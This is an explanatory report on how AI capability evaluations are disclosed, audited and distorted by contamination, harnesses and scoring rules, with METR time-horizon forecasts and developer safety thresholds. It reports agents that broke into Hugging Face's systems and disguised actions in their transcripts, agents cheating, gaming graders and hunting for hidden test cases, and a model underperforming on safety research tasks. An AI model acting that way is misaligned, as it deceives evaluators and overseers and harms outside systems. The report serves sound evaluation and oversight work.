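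Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Its *Funders* repeats the commitment and lists its work for OpenAI, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. It also gives the full prompt and the limit of one million tokens per problem, and reports that a June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42 percent of the problems.

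These notices let readers account for OpenAI's advantage but don't remove it, because other developers can't practice on the problems OpenAI owns. Epoch AI chose different terms for a newer benchmark of unsolved problems. Companies can pay to use the programs that check solutions, and Epoch AI commits in *FrontierMath* to offering this access uniformly and never exclusively.

### Checks that do not rest on the developer's word

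A dishonest company can give false answers on a disclosure form. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Someone other than the developer therefore has to run at least some of the tests.

The ARC Prize Foundation's policy is to run companies' models on its puzzle tests itself and publish the settings, along with replays of the games on ARC-AGI-3. It reports a single run at each setting, so a company can't submit the best of several. It publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public, and sponsors can't delay publication. The foundation also audits the code of outside entries. If it finds that somebody has targeted the hidden tasks or otherwise manipulated a result, it can remove the score, announce the removal and permanently bar the developer.

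ARC Prize accepts money and computing credits from AI companies. It discloses all donors. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review the policy, but they don't review each result.

The rules leave some gaps. A single run doesn't show how much the score would vary between runs. The policy also sets no deadline for publishing the score of a model that is never released, so a company could apparently have a model tested, see a poor score and drop the model without the public finding out. The foundation's limit of $10,000 per run does not seem to be strict, since its runs of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost more.

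Some questions require access to the developer's own records. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Angulo and colleagues report that the investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. They examined the agents' behavior over one week and relied on OpenAI for technical details of the attack. OpenAI removed some material from the investigators' report to protect trade secrets. According to a summary of the removals, nothing important to the conclusions was missing.

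The investigators estimated that agents had deliberately disguised some of their actions in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. Even if OpenAI had truthfully reported that it kept full transcripts, readers would not have known that some were false. A visit of this kind can uncover such problems, but only within the scope the developer agrees to.

Government evaluators, such as CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute, can also run their own tests. CAISI discovered that agents were looking up answers by searching transcripts from its own tests. Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share details of their evaluations with such institutes. The institutes are better placed than a university or a magazine to handle dangerous material. But the public learns only what an institute and the developer decide to publish.

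### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk," to evaluate them and document the methods and results for regulators. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it promise rigorous, reproducible evaluations with strong elicitation. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

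Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, a company can't submit only its best transcripts. Signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When those with annual revenue above $500 million release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns permit,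 and keep the full version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not specifically require developers to publish their harness, prompts or number of attempts.

NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests of language models covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyze and report the results.

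None of these texts would require the company behind the leap-day film to disclose its twenty runs. The European and Californian duties concern severe risks from the largest models, so they don't cover an advertisement for an accounting tool. General laws against misleading advertising might still apply.

### The case against fuller disclosure

There is good reason to keep a disclosure form short, since evaluators work under severe time pressure and a system card that fully documented fifty tests would be very long. Even a short form can include the number of attempts, the harness version and the spending limit, because these take only a sentence or two and software can copy them from the logs. These details also reveal no test questions and nothing about dangerous materials, so the other objections to disclosure hardly apply to them.

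Publishing test questions is riskier, because later models may train on them. Reed and colleagues argue that a single example question conveys much of what readers need at far less risk than publishing the whole test. Test makers can also publish their procedure for writing questions and keep the questions private. Running a test can expose its questions too. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing commercial models through their websites. Agreements not to retain the tasks, like those ARC Prize requires, reduce this risk.

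Misuse is a stronger objection to disclosure for tests of dangerous capabilities. A question about modifying a pathogen may itself be hazardous, and a prompt that gets the best performance from a model could help an attacker do the same. McCaslin and colleagues show how a developer could black out the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps in a sample question while leaving enough for readers to judge its difficulty. Blacking out details works less well for elicitation, since the prompt may be the hazardous part. Prompts and harnesses can also be trade secrets.

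For such cases, STREAM allows confidential review. The developer gives the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and loses no credit for the omission if the model report includes that body's statement about them. This answers most of the objection, because someone outside the company still checks the work but competitors and attackers don't see the details.

Readers then have to trust the reviewer, so they need to know who paid for the review, what the reviewer examined and what the developer withheld. The METR investigators disclosed all three. Readers would learn almost nothing from a statement that an unnamed expert "reviewed our methodology", since the expert might have read the prompts and all the transcripts or only the company's summary.

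## Effects on forecasts and on risk thresholds

Forecasters and safety teams rely on many scores at once, so hidden help can mislead them even when no single score matters much. Forecasters extrapolate from the results of successive models to predict when AI will reach a given ability. Safety teams compare results with a *risk threshold*, a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards.

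### How inflation moves a forecast

Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months, and every measurement of it is too high by the same factor *c*. When the score reaches some target, the true capability is only 1/*c* of the target and still has to double log₂(*c*) times. The forecast date is therefore too early by

*d* × log₂(*c*) months.

With a doubling time of 6 months, inflating every score by a factor of 1.5 makes the forecast date 3.5 months too early, and a factor of 2 makes it 6 months too early. Because the factor is the same for every model, the estimated growth rate is still correct and the chart shows no sign of the error. The error disappears if the forecaster also set the target on the inflated scale, for example by taking the score at which companies started to use such systems for real work.

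Inflation that grows from model to model also changes the slope. This is a realistic worry, since copies of a test spread as it ages and newer agents are better at finding answers. If the true doubling time is 6 months and inflation grows by 2 percent a month, the measured capability doubles

1/6 + log₂(1.02) = 0.167 + 0.029 = 0.195 times a month,

which is a doubling time of about 5.1 months.

That small difference compounds. If the inflation began two years ago, it has now reached a factor of 1.02²⁴, or about 1.6, so a model that can really handle 10-hour tasks appears to handle 16-hour ones. True capability will reach 160 hours after four more doublings, in 24 months, but the forecaster expects it in 17. About four of the seven months of error come from the inflated starting point and three from the steeper trend line.

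If the inflation keeps growing at the same rate, the score will reach 160 hours in 17 months and the forecast will look correct, even though the true figure will be about 71 hours. If the test's makers close the leaks before then, the next model's score will fall below the trend, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a slowdown in AI progress.

### METR's time horizons

The trend that forecasters cite most often comes from METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, and the model may finish much faster.

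*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the average. An agent then attempts each task six times independently. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

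An agent with a two-hour horizon can have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve also shows how much an inflated success rate lengthens the horizon. Suppose an agent's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, and hidden help raises its success rate at the horizon from 50 to 60 percent. The odds there rise from 1 to 1.5. If the odds rise by the same factor on longer tasks, the horizon becomes 1.5 times as long. On a flatter curve, the same ten-point increase would lengthen it more.

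METR updated its set of tasks in January 2026, from 170 to 228. METR (2026) published the doubling times under both sets:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is weak evidence of the new tasks' effect, because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. In the second row, the doubling time fell by a fifth, mostly because of the new tasks. On the new task set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent.

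Even without contamination, the choice of doubling time can move a forecast by months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5.3 hours on the new tasks. Reaching 160 hours from there would take about 14 months at a doubling time of 89 days, 21 months at 131 days and 27 months at 165 days.

METR's individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The longest tasks are the main problem. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. According to The Decoder, only five tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least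 16 hours by May 2026.

Forecasts also depend on the statistical model. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier models' by less. If horizons double every 131 days, a 20 percent reduction equals about six weeks of progress. Because the mistake affected recent models most, it had also made progress look slightly faster than it was, as growing contamination would.

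ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. By the formula above, a constant factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by about five months on a 131-day trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the slope.

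The formula also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, which may not be true. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A little hidden help could thus lengthen a horizon a great deal between 2 and 30 minutes, but much less beyond that.

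### Cheating, exposure and the choice of harness

METR's greatest difficulty with recent models has been runs that succeed by improper means. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, looks for more by hand, and has several reviewers decide whether to change the score. The cases include acquired contamination and grader gaming. According to URIBurner's summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, and some agents had searched for hidden test cases.

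The scoring rule can affect a test result more than the choice of model does. The figures below for GPT-5.6 Sol come from eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), and those for GPT-5.4 come from the news site gentic.news.

| Model | Horizon if cheating counts as failure | Horizon if cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | About 13 hours |
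| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | More than 270 hours |

METR published the first model's result in April 2026 and evaluated the second in June. Between the two, the horizon doubled once if cheating counts as failure and more than four times if it counts as success. An evaluator who never read the transcripts would have seen a rapid acceleration, most of it due to a growing tendency to cheat. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the 270-hour estimate is far outside the range in which METR trusts its test. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

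The lower figures may be somewhat too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have solved it legitimately if the shortcut had been unavailable.

Exposure during training is less of a problem for METR than for a public benchmark, because METR tries to use tasks without published solutions and bars providers of open models from keeping its private tasks. But descriptions of many tasks are public. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could use these descriptions to choose training material, and that because so few tasks fell in some length ranges, practice on cybersecurity contests alone could lengthen a model's horizon. It gives no evidence that any developer has done this, and METR has since added tasks. Still, a developer could easily target the five tasks of 16 hours or more.

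METR chooses the harness for each model separately, using a small set of practice tasks. This gives each model a fair chance, but a better harness can then look like a better model. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. o3's estimated time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, which is about five weeks of progress at a 131-day doubling time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, or about eight weeks of progress. Only two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, had a statistically significant difference in average score, and on the new task set o3's horizon was nearly identical in Vivaria and Inspect.

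Those changes are small compared with the 36 points that memory features added to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. To tell whether a higher score comes from a better harness or a better model, a tester also has to run the old model in the new harness.

### How large is the effect on real forecasts?

No published study seems to have measured how far contamination moved a forecast of AI capability. The reanalyses by ErnestScribbler and Fithian vary other assumptions. A study of contamination would have to identify the exposed tasks for every model on the chart, rescore the models without them, refit the line and compare the predicted dates. Identifying these tasks is the hard part, because most audits have little power to detect exposure.

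One can calculate how much inflation it would take to explain a suspicious trend. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the company's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. To explain the whole acceleration, growing inflation would have to account for 47 percent (0.9/1.9) of the index's gain since October. That is a lot to attribute to exposure without direct evidence, though a smaller share could easily go unnoticed. METR thinks AI itself probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence.

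Other gaps are probably larger than any caused by contamination. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant factor of 33 equals about five doublings, or 22 months if horizons double every 131 days.

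This gap could exist without any contamination. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. Naam also converts a general index of benchmark scores to time horizons, which adds error. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark time horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to an AI, but it is a poor measure of hidden help.

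Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. A forecaster who had discounted the steep recent trend as mostly contamination would have been even further off.

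In November 2026, METR reported that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research were both improving quickly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### How developers use test results

A forecast can directly inform a safety decision. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. METR checked whether the model fitted the historical trend, extended the trend to cover future models, and compared the predicted abilities with those needed to cause specific kinds of harm. It also looked for signs that it had badly underestimated the model. A true horizon at the top of the range would put the model about five months further along the trend than the central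 estimate does.

The largest developers publish frameworks that link test results to safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. Automated tests are the first screen, and if they suggest that a model may have reached a level, OpenAI can investigate further with experts. An internal safety group reviews the evidence. OpenAI also calls tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering an important part of the framework, so a contaminated coding benchmark can distort these forecasts as well as a product launch.

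The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses tests as early warnings. It defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds that a model should trigger before it reaches a critical level, which gives the company time to prepare safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has relied heavily on whether the company can rule out danger. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help with chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, gives a larger role to regular risk reports, which weigh test results together with safeguards and other evidence.

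The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about elicitation. Companies that sign it promise to use state-of-the-art methods that minimize the risk of underestimating a model, including the risk that the model deceives its testers. They can adjust the harness, the tools and the computing power, or train the model further. At a minimum, they have to match the effort that realistic attackers could manage and the tools that the model will have in ordinary use.

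### Two errors

A tester can wrongly conclude that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50 percent on a set of hacking tasks. A model scores 55 percent because it has read published solutions to some of the tasks, but it would score only 40 percent on new ones. The developer then restricts a model that is less capable than its score suggests. Customers lose a useful tool, and staff who discover the reason may take the next warning less seriously.

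A test can also understate a model's ability if it falls short of what an attacker would do. If a model can break into a certain kind of server on 5 percent of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts will see no success about 60 percent of the time. An attacker who makes a hundred will almost certainly succeed at least once, and will know it because a successful break-in is obvious. The relevant figure is therefore pass@k, where k is the number of attempts the attacker can make. Testers can also miss the ability if their harness is clumsy, or if the model refuses their request but would comply with a different wording.

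The second error is usually worse. Suppose that failing to restrict a dangerous model costs 20 times as much as needlessly restricting a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worth their cost when

20 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*),

that is, when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. The factor of 20 is invented, but any large ratio means that a developer should act well before it is sure. That is why "we could not rule it out" was a sensible reason to restrict Claude Opus 4.

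Despite the asymmetry, exposure can still be harmful in a safety test. If an old model has memorized most of a test and scores 90 percent, a much more capable successor may score only 93. A safety team that looks for large jumps in score between models would then miss a real jump in capability.

### Why a hand-built harness belongs in a safety test

A harness full of strategies for ARC-AGI-3 weakens the claim that a model can work out unfamiliar games, since people did part of the thinking. A safety tester, however, wants to know what a determined person could do *with* the model, and that person can write strategies too. If the tester's harness contains a good network scanner and ten pages of advice on common security flaws, an attacker can have both. This knowledge is not privileged, because it is available under the conditions of the safety tester's claim.

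Some help remains privileged even here. If a harness includes the exact flaw in the test server, it gives the model information that an attacker facing a new target would still have to find. The tester's resources also have to be comparable to the attacker's. A harness that took thirty specialists a year to build is reasonable if the concern is a hostile government, but results obtained with it would exaggerate what a lone criminal could do this month.

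A demonstration that exaggerates a model's capability may not do so for long, because outsiders keep improving harnesses after a model's release and other people can copy a good one in minutes. A developer can withdraw access to a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights people have downloaded, so the safety test for such a model has to cover improvements that nobody has made yet.

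### METR's elicitation guidelines

In 2024 METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without testers doing all of that work. Testers use one set of tasks, the *dev set*, to improve the prompts, tools and training, and a separate *test set* for the final score. They then sort the remaining failures into three groups.

*Spurious failures* have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the harness may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. Testers should correct these failures even on the test set, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. *Real failures*, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Testers try to reduce them on the dev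 set but leave them alone on the test set. *Tradeoffs* fall in between, because a change that helps on one task could hurt on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but one that checks less will make mistakes on other tasks. Testers can either correct tradeoffs like spurious failures or try to reduce them on the dev set and then accept what remains.

The rule about missing knowledge closely matches the idea of privileged knowledge. The tester can add a fact the model lacks to the prompt if it would help on every task, such as today's date or how the model's tools work. If the model fails because it lacks a hint that only one task needs, that counts as a real failure.

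In a safety test, counting a refusal as a success is a rough way to account for the possibility that someone will remove the refusals with a little extra training. The same scoring would be indefensible in an advertisement, because the customer's agent would refuse too.

The guidelines also protect against overfitting. If an agent scores much higher on the dev set than on the test set, the testers may have fitted it to the tasks they practiced on, and they should try a less specialized version. An overfitted agent can do worse on new tasks than a plainer one, and so understate the danger. To exclude a task for memorization, testers need specific evidence beyond an unusually high score, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, or a high score from an agent that evidently did not understand the task. Without that rule, a company could explain away every alarming result as contamination.

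METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Its later time-horizon tests keep the central idea of separating a small dev set from a larger test set, and METR settles on a harness before running the test set. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks added for GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and cheating, and OpenAI answered a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. The 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also separates tuning tasks from final ones.

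### Does a low score on an exposed test show inability?

One argument for using old, leaked benchmarks in safety work is that exposure to a test raises a model's score, so a model that fails even with that advantage would have to lack the ability being tested.

This is right about exposure. If a model scores 10 percent on hacking puzzles whose solutions have been online for years, the leaked solutions are no reason to think its true score is higher. But several other things can lower a score, and the conclusion holds only if none of them did.

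The test may reject correct answers, as many of the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified did. OpenAI built that benchmark because the original SWE-bench risked understating what models could do.

The tester may have used a poor harness, allowed too few attempts, or left the model's refusals in place. A later user can change all three, so the score depends on the test setup as much as on the model.

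A model being tested may be holding back. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. METR's guidelines suggest a way to check whether a testing procedure would uncover hidden ability. Researchers train a model to perform badly unless it sees a password, then run the whole procedure on it without the password. If it scores as high as it would with the password, the procedure can recover at least that kind of hidden ability.

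Exposure itself occasionally lowers a score, for example when a model gives a memorized answer to an altered question.

Finally, the test may cover the wrong skill. Low scores on puzzles from hacking competitions are weak evidence about whether a model can write an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password.

A low score is more reassuring when the elicitation is stronger. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a harmless model would score low 95 percent of the time. If a dangerous model would score low only 5 percent of the time under strong elicitation, a low score reduces the probability of danger from 20 to about 1 percent. If it would score low 60 percent of the time under weak elicitation, a low score reduces that probability only to about 14 percent. With the earlier cost ratio of 20 to 1, the team could do without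 extra safeguards in the first case but not in the second.

### Which correction each decision needs

The same score may need a downward correction for one purpose and an upward one for another.

| Decision | Most damaging error | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Predict when a capability will arrive | Inflation that grows from model to model | Rescore every model under one rule, without exposed tasks, and refit the trend |
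| Judge whether a new model is a leap | A change of harness, tasks or scoring rule | Run the old model under the new conditions too |
| Restrict a model after a high score | Exposure, or answers found during the test | Retest on new tasks, and keep the safeguards on in the meantime |
| Release a model after a low score | Weak elicitation, few attempts, refusals or deliberate underperformance | Improve the harness on separate tasks, allow as many attempts as an attacker could make, and add a margin for later improvements |
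| Credit a model with general problem-solving | Task knowledge from the harness's builders | Use a plain common harness and unfamiliar kinds of task |
| Buy an agent for a particular job | A test that differs from the job | Run the product as sold on a sample of the buyer's own new tasks |
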